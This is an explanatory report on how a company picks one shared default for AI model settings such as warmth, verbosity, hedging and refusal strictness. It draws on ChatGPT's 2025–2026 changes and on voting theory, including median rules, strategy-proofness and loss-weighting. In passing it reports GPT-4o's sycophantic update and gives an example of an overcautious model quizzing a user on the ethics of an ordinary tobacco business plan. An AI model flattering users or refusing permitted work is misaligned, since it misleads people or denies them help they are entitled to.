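# Choosing One Shared Default for an AI Model When Users Want Different Amounts of the Same Thing

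## The problem of one setting for many users

An AI model that serves the public has to behave in some way before a user tells it how. Its answers have a certain length, tone and number of caveats, and it refuses some requests. In this report, a dial is a feature like these that can go higher or lower on a single scale, and a setting is the value chosen on it. Users want different settings, but the company that runs the model usually picks one for everybody, at least as a starting point. How it should pick is a question for voting theory and the economics of defaults as much as for machine learning.

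### ChatGPT's tone, August to December 2025

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI publicly adjusted how warm its chatbot, ChatGPT, was. In early August it replaced an older model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. Griffin (2025), in *OpenAI says it is updating ChatGPT’s personality as users rage*, reported complaints on Reddit and other forums that the new model was not friendly or "warm" enough. OpenAI had suggested beforehand that users would not want to switch back, but it let them do so soon after the launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then promised an update that would be warmer than GPT-5 but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", a level between the two models chosen with the majority in mind.

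In mid-August, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) included the announcement and a post in which Altman predicted that most users would like GPT-5 better, but said the real solution was to let people customize its style. BGR's writer, a longtime user, had been content with the colder GPT-5. Others evidently disliked the change too, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* described a backlash that had already begun.

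OpenAI changed the default again on 12 November 2025. *GPT-5.1* (2025) introduced a warmer successor to GPT-5 and printed old and new answers side by side. In one example, a user had spilled coffee before a meeting and feared looking like an idiot. GPT-5 sympathized, explained that people overestimate how much others notice them, and suggested keeping a stain-removing pen to hand. GPT-5.1 Thinking offered to coach the user through the feeling and ended with "Take a breath. You're good." Some users might prefer GPT-5's more practical answer.

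This time OpenAI also expanded ChatGPT's menu of preset styles to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. It wrote that style preferences vary "from person to person and even from conversation to conversation". On 19 December, with some users already complaining about the tone of the next model, GPT-5.2, it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Each could be set to more, less or default, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). TechRadar's reviewer would have preferred sliders (*ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*). The December controls still let users adjust the amount of a particular trait, though only coarsely, whereas presets such as Professional, Quirky and Cynical have no obvious order.

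A year later, the same thing happened with a smaller setting, how often ChatGPT uses people's names. In September 2026, some users complained that it addressed them by name at the start of nearly every reply, so OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After GPT-6.2 came out in late November, users complained that it used their names too little, and one counted six conversations in which it never did. In December, Justin Bleuel of OpenAI announced a fix and said "we, admittedly, overcorrected!" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*).

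That kind of overshoot can be fixed by moving the setting part of the way back. The disagreement over tone has no such fix, because any added warmth that pleases one group makes the model worse for people who liked GPT-5 as it was. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem before GPT-5 existed. In its spring 2025 post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

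### Verbosity, hedging and refusal strictness

Verbosity is how much a model writes in answer to a question, and equal steps on a verbosity control may not change the answer by equal amounts. OpenAI gave software developers such a control with GPT-5, with low, medium and high settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) shows the model explaining why the sky is blue at each setting. The low and medium answers both run to roughly 90 words, and differ mainly in that the medium one puts some of its points in a list. The high answer is well over twice as long and also covers haze, polarized sunglasses and the skies of Mars.

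Hedging is how much a model qualifies what it tells the user. OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's styles shows replies to someone whose message has gone unanswered for an hour and who wonders whether they are overthinking it. In the Professional style, the reply is that they probably are. In the Efficient style, it is "Without more data you cannot conclude anything." Both replies are defensible, but some users may find the first glib while others find the second maddening. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced hedging for everyone with an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut what the company considered unnecessary caveats and dead ends.

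Refusal strictness is how readily a model declines a request or gives a warning before helping. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A lenient model writes the plan, while a stricter one first asks the user a series of ethical questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for how its models should behave, classifies the stricter response as a violation.

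### Where a setting lives and who can move it

OpenAI can fix a setting while it trains a model. It teaches the model the company's written rules and also uses feedback from the public, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, only OpenAI can change a setting fixed this way, and it has to train the model further to do so.

A quicker method is to use a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company places before the conversation, normally out of the user's sight. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, the company updated the same model again to make it "more measured and grounded in tone".

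A system prompt can set the default level of detail as a number. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, reproduced text that another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted from GPT-5. It set the desired "oververbosity" of answers at 3, on a scale from 1, the minimum needed to satisfy the request, to 10, the fullest detail, with explanations and perhaps several examples. The model was to treat the number only as a default and follow any length preferences a developer or user expressed. Willison could not confirm the text but thought it accurate, partly because similar prompts had leaked before.

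Developers who build products on a model can also write their own instructions and set parameters such as verbosity, which defaults to medium. An explicit request takes priority over the verbosity setting, so a model asked for five paragraphs should write five at any setting, though the paragraphs may be shorter or longer.

Finally, ChatGPT users can pick a preset, adjust warmth or emoji use, save custom instructions that apply to every conversation, or ask for a shorter answer. OpenAI notes on the same help page that none of the presets changes the safety rules.

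When instructions from different levels conflict, OpenAI wants its models to follow the one with higher authority. Since September 2025, the levels have been, from highest to lowest, root (rules that nothing in a conversation can override), system, developer, user and guideline (ordinary defaults for style). So if a developer instructs a model to answer in two sentences, the model should do so even when a user of that developer's app asks for ten.

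The levels also combine, so a change at one can upset a choice made at another. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to review any "be concise" instruction in their prompts. A developer who wrote that line to correct a wordy model may now get answers that are too short. A similar problem affected users' own choices in January 2026, when OpenAI reduced the standard time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people select when they want more reasoning, and did not restore it until 4 February.

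A company can also withdraw a choice. OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026 and moved the people who had selected it to the default, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A month earlier, it had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although some users had gone back to that model for its warmth.

### Peaks, fixed settings and defaults

A user has single-peaked preferences if they like exactly one setting best, called their peak, and like settings on each side of it less the further away they are. In symbols, a user with peak *p* prefers *y* to *x* whenever *x* < *y* ≤ *p* or *p* ≤ *y* < *x*.

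The condition applies only to settings on the same side of the peak. Someone whose ideal answer length is 5 must prefer 6 to 8, and 4 to 2, but may rank 2 above 6, for instance because padding annoys them more than brevity does. The condition rules out a second peak, so a user who wants either a one-line answer or a full treatment, but nothing in between, does not have single-peaked preferences. The settings must also lie in the same order for everybody. Lengths plainly do, but it is hard to say what the order would be for a menu like ChatGPT's presets.

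A shared setting can be fixed, meaning that users cannot change it, or a default, meaning that it applies unless the user changes it. Users opt out when they replace the default with a setting of their own. The opt-out cost is the effort, attention or knowledge this takes, including knowing that the control exists.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also separates hard rules from defaults. No user or developer can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping a user to make a bomb. Defaults are the model's "best guess" at what people want when they have not said, and OpenAI concedes that they "will not work for all users and contexts". Users and developers can therefore adjust how strictly the model refuses, but only within the limits set by the hard rules. OpenAI also deliberately makes some defaults harder to change than others. A model may adjust its tone on a hint from the conversation,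 but OpenAI wants it to depart from truthfulness or objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so that such a change cannot happen unnoticed.

### Seven users and one dial

Suppose a model has seven users and an answer-length setting that runs from 0 to 10. The users' preferences are single-peaked, with peaks at 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Four want short answers, one wants a moderate length, and two want long ones. The company knows these preferences and has to choose one setting for everyone.

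| Setting | Where it comes from | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The commonest peak | It suits two users exactly; no other setting suits more than one |
| 3 | The median, with three peaks below it and three above | Against any rival setting, at least four of the seven users prefer it |
| 4.29 | The mean, 30 divided by 7 | It gives the smallest sum of squared distances from the peaks |
| 5 | The midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks | Nobody is more than 4 steps from their peak |

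Each of these numbers has a defender, and they spread over nearly a third of the dial even though nobody disputes what any user wants. Whether the company fixes the setting or only makes it a default matters at least as much as which number it picks. If the dial is fixed at 3, a user who wants 9 is stuck with 3, but if 3 is only a default, that user can switch to 9 after finding out how to ask for it. If opting out took no effort, all seven users would get the setting they want and the company's choice would hardly matter. If nobody opted out, the default would have the same effect as a fixed setting.

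Supporters of the median rule choose the middle peak, here 3, because no majority would vote to replace it. Another approach is to minimize users' total loss from missing their peaks. This can lead to the mean if large misses count for much more than small ones, while considering only the worst-placed user leads to 5. Others want the default that the fewest users will bother to change. With these seven users that is 2, if they accept a gap of one step and opt out over anything larger. Advocates of personalization would give different users different settings, either chosen by the users or inferred by the system. For some settings, especially refusal strictness, there is a case for limits that don't depend on what users want. In practice a company may never openly choose among these views, because the setting emerges from training on people's ratings of answers, and that training has its own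 rule built in.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact. The first is whether preferences lie on one line with one peak. The majority argument for the median depends on this, and if many people want either very short or very long answers, a setting in the middle may please almost nobody. The second is whether users change the default. A poor default does little harm if they readily change it, but if they seldom do, the company has in effect decided for them, and a user who prefers 9 stays at 3. The third is whether the settings users like are good for them. All four numbers in the table are based on satisfying the peaks, yet in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that had become flattering because, by its own account, the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

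## The case for the median setting

### Galton and the middlemost estimate

In 1907 the English statistician Francis Galton wrote three letters to *Nature* about how a group should choose a number when its members prefer different ones, such as a jury fixing damages or a council deciding how much money to grant. According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Galton started from the principle that every juror or councillor should have equal authority. Averaging violates this principle because a juror who names an absurd sum moves the average more than one who names a sensible sum. Galton wrote that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a line Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

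Galton proposed the median instead. If a jury picks any higher sum, more than half of its members will think it too much, and if it picks any lower sum, more than half will think it too little.

Galton's letters are now better known for their account of a contest at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess the dressed weight of an ox. Galton borrowed the 787 legible tickets and found that the median guess was 1,207 pounds, while the true weight was 1,198. When a correspondent asked about the mean, he calculated it as 1,197, one pound off. The blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* collects the relevant passages, along with a dispute over why popular retellings feature the mean when Galton always defended the median.

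The mean came closer than the median to the ox's weight, and Pearson adds that the median generally has the larger probable error when statisticians work with careful measurements. But choosing a default answer length differs from guessing an ox's weight, because there is no true length to approach when seven users nearly all want different ones. Galton's main argument was about what a group would vote for, so it holds whether or not there is a right answer.

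Galton also noted that removing one person's figure shifts the median by only half a place in the ranking, but in a small group it can shift the mean a long way. In a paper of 1899, he suggested a way to estimate the median without asking anyone to name a figure. The group picks two sums and takes a show of hands for "less than the lower", "between" and "more than the higher", and the median is then estimated on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve. With the seven users and trial settings of 2.5 and 6, three users would choose the first option, two the second and two the third, and Galton's method would put the median at about 3.3, close to the true 3. A company could do much the same by asking users whether an answer was too long or too short.

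### Black's theorem

The economist Duncan Black turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in 1948. The forum post *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948* reproduces his set-up, in which a committee with an odd number of members votes on motions. The motions lie in some order along a line, and every member's preferences over them have a single peak. Black showed that the median peak gets a majority against any other motion.

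A majority of users prefers the median peak, *m*, to any other setting, *x*. If *x* is higher than *m*, everyone whose peak is at or below *m* prefers *m*, because *m* either is their peak or lies between their peak and *x*. These users are more than half of the total, since *m* is the middle peak. If *x* is lower than *m*, the same argument applies to everyone whose peak is at or above *m*.

The seven users' peaks are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The median setting of 3 beats the mean of 4.29 by four votes to three, because the users at 1, 2, 2 and 3 all want less than 4.29. It also beats 2, the most common peak, by four to three, with the votes of the users at 3, 5, 8 and 9. The proof doesn't depend on how users compare settings on opposite sides of their peaks. The user at 5 might prefer 3 to 9 or 9 to 3, and 3 would win either way. Vlek points out in the lecture slides *Duncan Black* that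 at most one motion, here a setting, can beat every other, since two such motions would have to beat each other.

In Black's model, a committee chooses one motion for everybody, so his theorem applies most directly to a fixed setting. The theorem also requires that the options lie along a single line. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not carry over to options that differ in more than one dimension.

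Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, use the theorem to make a new case for the median. They assume that a company knows people's peaks but not how they rank the other settings, which is likely in practice. They look for a rule whose choice never loses a majority vote to a rejected setting, whatever the unseen rankings are, and stays the same when only the most extreme peaks move. They prove that the median is the only efficient rule that meets both conditions, where "efficient" means never picking a setting if everyone would prefer some other one. Their argument is a modern form of Galton's objection to cranks, and it doesn't assume that anybody is trying to cheat.

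### Why single peaks prevent voting cycles

Sometimes no setting wins a majority against every alternative. Suppose three users rank short, medium and long answers. From best to worst, the first ranks them short, medium, long; the second medium, long, short; and the third long, short, medium. Two of the three then prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short, so whichever length the company chooses, a majority would rather have a different one.

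Cycles like this are behind the most famous negative result in voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet four conditions at once. No one person's preferences may always decide the group's ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. And the method must work whatever rankings people have. Starr and Kravitz (2009) explain in their lecture notes, *Salvaging Majority Rule*, that any three of these conditions can be met together. Assuming single-peaked preferences gives up the fourth condition, because it excludes some rankings.

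In the example, the ranking they exclude is long, short, medium. A user with that ranking prefers both extremes to the middle and so has two peaks. Rearranging the options wouldn't help, because each of the three is some user's last choice, and a user with a single peak never ranks the middle option last.

Single peaks prevent every such cycle. Take three settings *a* < *b* < *c* and suppose a majority prefers *a* to *b*. All of those people must have peaks below *b*, since anyone with a peak at *b* or higher would prefer *b* to *a*. They therefore also prefer *b* to *c*. So the same majority prefers *a* to *c*, and *c* cannot beat *a* to complete the cycle. A cycle in the other direction fails for the same reason. Leaving ties aside, majority voting therefore ranks all the settings in a consistent order, with the median at the top.

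### Why averages invite exaggeration

So far we have assumed that the company knows every user's peak. If it has to ask, users may not tell the truth, and whether lying helps them depends on the rule. A rule is strategy-proof if no user can gain by misreporting their peak, whatever the others report.

The mean is not strategy-proof. The user whose peak is 5 would get 4.29 by reporting honestly. By reporting 10, they raise the total from 30 to 35 and the mean to exactly 5. Other users can also exaggerate, in either direction. If everyone exaggerates as far as the dial allows, the users at 1, 2, 2 and 3 all report 0, and the users at 5, 8 and 9 all report 10. The mean of these reports happens to be 4.29 again, and nobody can do better by changing their own report. But the company has learned only that four users want less than 4.29 and three want more. It would have got the same mean if the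 user at 9 had really wanted 5.

Under the median rule, the user at 5 gains nothing by misreporting. Reporting 10, or anything else above 3, leaves the median at 3. Reporting less than 3 moves the median down to 2, which this user likes even less. The same is true for everyone else, since a user on one side of the median can only move it further away. Even if the users at 5, 8 and 9 agree to report 10, the median is still 3.

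### Moulin's theorem and the phantom votes

Strategy-proofness is rarer than it may seem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, showed that if people may have any preferences at all, a voting rule that can select three or more outcomes is strategy-proof only if it always follows one particular voter's preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied the case where preferences are single-peaked and each person reports only a peak. He showed that with *n* users, every strategy-proof, efficient and anonymous rule takes the median of the *n* reported peaks and *n* − 1 extra numbers that the designer fixes in advance. A rule is anonymous if it makes no difference who submitted which report. Theorists call the extra numbers phantom votes, or phantoms.

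With seven users there are six phantoms, and the rule picks the seventh-lowest of the thirteen numbers. The designer can get quite different results from the same seven users by placing the phantoms differently.

| Where the six phantoms are | Setting chosen | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 0 and three at 10 | 3 | The ordinary median, because the phantoms cancel out |
| Two at 0 and four at 10 | 5 | The fifth-lowest peak |
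| All six at 10 | 9 | The highest peak |
| All six at 6 | 6 | A standing choice of 6, unless all seven peaks lie on the same side of it |
| One each at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | 4 | A compromise close to the mean |

Phantoms don't weaken the protection against lying, because they are fixed votes. A designer can therefore use them to make the default more cautious. Suppose the dial is refusal strictness, with 10 the strictest, and the seven peaks are the same as before. A company that thinks wrongly helping is worse than wrongly refusing could put two phantoms at 0 and four at 10. Strictness would then fall to a given level only if at least five of the seven users, rather than four, wanted that level or lower. With millions of users and all the phantoms at the two ends, the designer is in effect choosing a percentile of the peaks, such as the 70th instead of the 50th.

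The cautious rule gives up the majority argument, because it selects 5 when four of the seven users would rather have 3. Because there is one phantom fewer than there are users, the result also always falls within the range of the users' peaks, so a company that wants to be stricter than any of its users has to justify that on other grounds.

Real controls often have only a few settings, like OpenAI's verbosity control for developers. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proved versions of Moulin's results that cover such controls, because they allow the settings to be any subset of the line.

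A person may also find a range of settings acceptable. Miller (2026), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, works out how to combine such ranges. One example is a developer asking evaluators whether a model's answers lean too far to the political left or right. Suppose three evaluators would accept 1 to 6, 2 to 3, and 4 to 5. If the developer takes a majority vote on each point, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 both pass but the gap between them fails, which makes no sense as a standard. Taking the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends gives 2 to 5. Miller shows that if evaluators' preferences over ranges are single-peaked in a suitable sense, rules of this type are strategy-proof, while anonymous rules that average the ends are not.

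### Medians in AI training

Companies often train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They do not usually ask users to name a peak. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether raters can gain by lying and whether using a median can prevent this.

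They assume that each answer has measurable features and that each rater gives each feature a weight, so an answer's value to a rater is the weighted sum of its features. They then show that raters can manipulate two existing methods for handling disagreement. Their example has two raters and two answers with two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both features, while answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so a system that maximizes total value picks A. But if the brevity rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's total falls to ½ and B wins, which raises the brevity rater's actual benefit from ½ to ¾.

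The damage can be much worse. In another of their examples, one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that in fact matters to nobody. The system then chooses an answer that is worth almost nothing to anyone, even though a very good one is available.

A strategy-proof method would prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can do *k* times worse than the best possible outcome, where *k* is the number of raters. With ten raters, it may deliver a tenth of the achievable benefit. The reason goes back to work by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. If raters may rank answers in any way, a strategy-proof method has to follow a single rater, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among rules like these. Following one rater can mean choosing that person's favourite over an answer that all the others like nearly as much as their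 own favourites.

The method avoids this problem by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, takes the median weight on each feature, and trains the model to do well even if the estimates are somewhat off. Honesty would be every rater's best policy if the weights were known exactly. Because they are estimated, a rater can gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes.

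The method still sacrifices some welfare. Part of the bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of raters, even when they all agree, so a company that doubled its raters would need four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part level. The rest of the bound shrinks as raters are added, but only if the median weight approaches the average weight, which happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average. If opinions are lopsided, as with the seven users, adding more people in the same proportions leaves the gap between the median and the average unchanged.

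This result also doesn't fully fit the problem of setting a dial. A rater who gives length a fixed weight always prefers more of it or always prefers less. No rater in the model has a peak at 3, so the method would push length to one end of the dial, depending on the sign of the median weight. Adding the square of length as a second feature would allow peaks in the middle, but the method requires features that can vary independently, and length and its square cannot. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore apply Moulin's idea to training, but his theorem does not quite carry over.

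Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, suppose that the company already has people's reported preferences and ask which ways of combining them are strategy-proof. One answer is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face, counting only which option each person favours, so that a strong preference has no more influence than a weak one. Another is to pick one person at random and follow their preferences throughout. Separate votes work well for a dial. If the company asks the seven users "higher than 1?", "higher than 2?" and so on, and follows the majority each time, the setting will rise to 3 and stop there.

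### Would anyone lie to a chatbot?

This protection matters only if people would otherwise misreport what they want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how a company combines their answers, and notes that they may well want to steer the model. That is plausible for some raters. A rater on a small panel has real influence, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider raters who want a model to favour their own political narrative.

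Lying to move the default is much less plausible for an ordinary user. ChatGPT has so many users that nobody can expect one thumbs-down on a wordy answer to change the default. Most users also do not know how OpenAI uses the clicks, so they could not work out which lie would help. People have more reason to exaggerate in public complaints like those that preceded GPT-4o's return, because if a company responds more to angrier complaints, mildly annoyed users benefit from sounding furious. Counting each person's preferred setting once would remove that incentive.

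However, the median offers much less protection against people who vote more than once. If the user at 9 opens two extra accounts and reports 10 from both, the median of the nine reports is 5 instead of 3. Strategy-proofness guarantees that a person can't gain by misreporting their preference, but it assumes that the company can tell how many people there are.

Careless ratings may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter and weight preference data from ordinary, unvetted users by quality. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not express a preference at all, because people make up an answer on the spot or understand the question differently. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.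 A majority verdict is the median of a set of yes-or-no votes, so using the median does not solve this problem. A few extreme answers have little effect on the median, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, and enough errors in one direction will shift the median too.

Strategy-proofness is a useful extra for a mass-market chatbot, but Galton gave stronger reasons to choose the median: each person counts once, and no majority would vote for a different setting.

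### Near-ties and strong feelings

The median can be very stable or very unstable, depending on whether there are users near the middle. Suppose 501 users want a warmth setting of 2 and 500 want 8. The median is 2. If one person switches from 2 to 8, the median jumps to 8, while the mean barely moves, from 4.997 to 5.003. A company that estimated the median from a sample of these users could easily get 8 by chance, and one that updated it every month could switch back and forth between 2 and 8.

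Phantoms can help with this. If the designer spreads 1,000 of them evenly along the dial, the rule gives 5.00 before the switch and 5.01 after it, and remains strategy-proof. But 5 is nobody's favourite, and 501 of the 1,001 users would vote to replace it with 2. The designer has to choose between a setting that a bare majority supports and one that barely changes after the switch.

The other weakness is that the median does not depend on how much anyone loses. Suppose the users at 8 and 9 are beginners who cannot follow a short answer, while the four users who want 3 or less would only have to skim a longer one. The median is still 3, as it would be if the beginners hardly cared. Asking users how strongly they feel, and counting their answers, would give them a reason to exaggerate, which they lack when the median disregards intensity. Economists have devised payment schemes that make it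 costly to overstate a preference, and several researchers have adapted them to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical in real applications. Without payments, a company that wants to give more weight to larger losses needs evidence of those losses beyond the users' own word.

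## The case for weighing how much each user loses

The main alternative to the median rule is to choose the shared setting that minimizes the total harm from mismatch. To do this, a company needs a loss curve, which gives the harm to a user at each distance between the setting and their peak. The best setting depends heavily on the shape of that curve.

### The median, the mean and the midpoint

On the simplest loss curve, a user's loss grows by the same amount with every step away from their peak. The total loss is then the sum of the distances, and the median minimizes it. If the company moves the seven users' setting slightly above or below 3, four users lose and three gain, all by the same amount. So when losses rise in a straight line, the median is best for welfare as well as for winning votes.

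However, a user's loss may grow faster than the distance between the default and what they wanted. Someone who wanted one paragraph can skim two but may give up on ten. If the loss is the square of the distance, a miss of 6 is 36 times as bad as a miss of 1, and the mean gives the lowest total loss. This is because moving the default slightly towards a user reduces that user's loss in proportion to how far away they are, so the total is lowest where the distances to the users below and above have equal sums. At the mean of 4.29, the distances to the four users below add up to 9.14, as do the distances to the three above.

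A company that cares only about the largest loss can ignore everyone except the users at 1 and 9, and should choose the midpoint between them.

| Setting | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (commonest peak) | 18 | 96 | 7 |
| 3 (median) | **17** | 71 | 6 |
| 4.29 (mean) | 18.3 | **59.4** | 4.7 |
| 5 (midpoint) | 19 | 63 | **4** |

The three rules belong to a family that raises each distance to some power and chooses the default with the lowest total. The first power gives 3, the second 4.29 and the third about 4.65, and higher powers approach 5. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a similar family to decide which users' feedback to collect. Changing one number in its formula shifts the goal from total welfare towards the worst-off user, and separate weights can give particular groups priority.

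A company may choose a high power for a factual reason or a moral one. The factual reason is that large misses may do disproportionate damage, which the company can test. The moral reason is that the company may think it unfair to leave anyone much worse off than others, even if each further step does the same damage, and no data on users can settle that question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats population weighting, equal weighting and helping the worst-off as different normative priorities. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) adds that even when everyone has fully stated their preferences, somebody still has to choose the rule for combining them, and who has the authority to choose it is a separate question.

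Losses may also be lopsided. Suppose each step too short hurts a user twice as much as each step too long. The total loss is then 30 at a setting of 3 but only 26 at 5, the best setting. The cautious version of the median rule, with two phantom votes at 0 and four at 10, also gives 5. So if the ratio is the same for everyone and the company fixes it in advance, the company can allow for lopsided losses without giving anyone a reason to lie.

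### Two camps

Now suppose that half of the users want 1 and half want 9. If losses are proportional to the distance from what each user wants, every setting from 1 to 9 gives the same total, because each step towards one group is an equal step away from the other. If losses rise with the square of the distance, 5 is the best setting. Everyone then loses 16, while at 1 half the users lose nothing and the other half lose 64, an average of 32.

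But once an answer is useless to someone, making it worse does little further damage. Suppose the loss is the square of the distance, capped at 9 once the distance reaches three steps. With the default at 5, everyone loses 9. With the default at 1, half the users lose 9 and the other half lose nothing, so the average loss is 4.5. The compromise is the worst choice because it gives everyone an answer they can't use. Setting the default to either group's preferred level halves the average loss, and offering both levels as settings removes it.

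Consider two equally large groups of users who want different amounts. A default halfway between them is better than either group's preferred amount if missing by half the gap hurts a user less than half as much as missing by the whole gap. If it hurts more than half as much, one group's preferred amount is better.

The same loss curve can pass this test for one pair of camps and fail it for another. If the camps are at 4 and 6, a setting of 5 gives every user a loss of 1. A setting of 4 gives half the users a loss of 4 and the rest none, an average of 2, so the compromise has the lower average loss. A medium-length answer may suit people who want slightly different lengths but be useless to a population split between those who want one-line answers and those who want full reports.

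With this loss curve, the best setting for the seven users is 2.6, the mean of the five lowest peaks. The users at 8 and 9 do not affect it, because no setting that suits the other five is close enough to help them. With an ordinary squared loss, those two users raise the best setting to 4.29. That is still 3.7 and 4.7 steps from their peaks, so if losses do level off, they gain nothing from the increase.

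Compromise can fail in this way even if every user has a single peak. Suppose 100 users are split evenly between 1 and 9, and one more user at 5 makes the median 5. If losses never become completely flat, so that users still slightly prefer a nearer setting, Black's theorem applies and 5 beats any rival by at least 51 votes to 50. Yet 5 could be almost useless to 100 of the 101 users.

The remedy is to look for more than one centre. Wikipedia's article *Central tendency* describes the standard statistical methods, which assign each person to the nearest of several centres and place the centres so that the distances between people and their centres are small. A company could offer these centres as a short menu, although it would still have to decide which one a new user gets first.

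### Users for whom a setting is decisive

So far, we have assumed that every user has the same loss curve. In practice, a setting that most people barely notice may make the product unusable for a few. Screen readers, which read text aloud for blind users, commonly speak the name of each emoji, so a reply full of emoji can be tiresome to listen to. A clinician checking a drug dose may need the exceptions that other users would skip.

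Maximising average welfare can easily sacrifice such a group. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares two models. Relative to the second, the first makes each member of the majority better off by some amount and each member of a minority worse off by the same amount. Training for the average favours the first model whenever the minority is less than half of the population, while training for the worst-off favours the second. Protecting the minority lowers average welfare by (1 − 2*ε*) times that amount, where *ε* is the minority's share of the population. For a minority of 2%, average welfare falls by 96% of the amount.

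The result changes if each minority user has much more to lose. Suppose 98 of 100 users slightly prefer emoji and two rely on screen readers. The majority would win a vote, but a default chosen to minimize total loss should favor the two if each would lose more than 49 times as much with emoji as each of the others would lose without them. That ratio is large, but it may be realistic when the majority would lose only a bit of charm and the minority would lose access.

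On the answer-length dial, much smaller differences in how much users lose can change the default. Suppose the users at 8 and 9 are clinicians, and they lose twice as much as the others for each step between the default and their preferred setting. The setting with the lowest total loss then moves from 3 to 5. If they lose three times as much, it moves to 8. A company that adopts this approach therefore needs fairly accurate estimates of how much each user loses per step.

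### Measuring intensity

The usual data for training AI models contain very little about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example in which one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another has better style on two other questions. If people only say which answer is better, the stylish model wins by two to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method based only on such judgments can always find the model people most prefer overall.

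They instead asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. This took raters about 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. In one experiment, raters chose between two models that differed on three questions, few enough for them to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the payment figures favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons.

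That is good evidence that people can tell large improvements from small ones, but it doesn't solve the problem of a shared default. The raters didn't have to pay the sums they named, and richer people may name larger sums for the same benefit. More importantly, Whitfill and Slocum were trying to learn only the developer's preference, and they proposed putting raters on a common scale by dividing each rater's figures by their standard deviation. This removes the difference between someone who cares intensely about every answer and someone who hardly cares about any, and a company would need to know that difference to weigh one user against another.

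Asking users how much they care is easier, but many will choose the top of the scale, even without meaning to exaggerate. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested an alternative with 3,551 Americans and ten policy issues. One group rated how strongly they favoured or opposed each policy, and a second also rated how important it was to them personally. A third had 100 credits to spend on votes. The credits used on an issue were the square of the number of votes cast on it, so one vote used 1 credit, two used 4, and ten used all 100, leaving none for the other nine issues.

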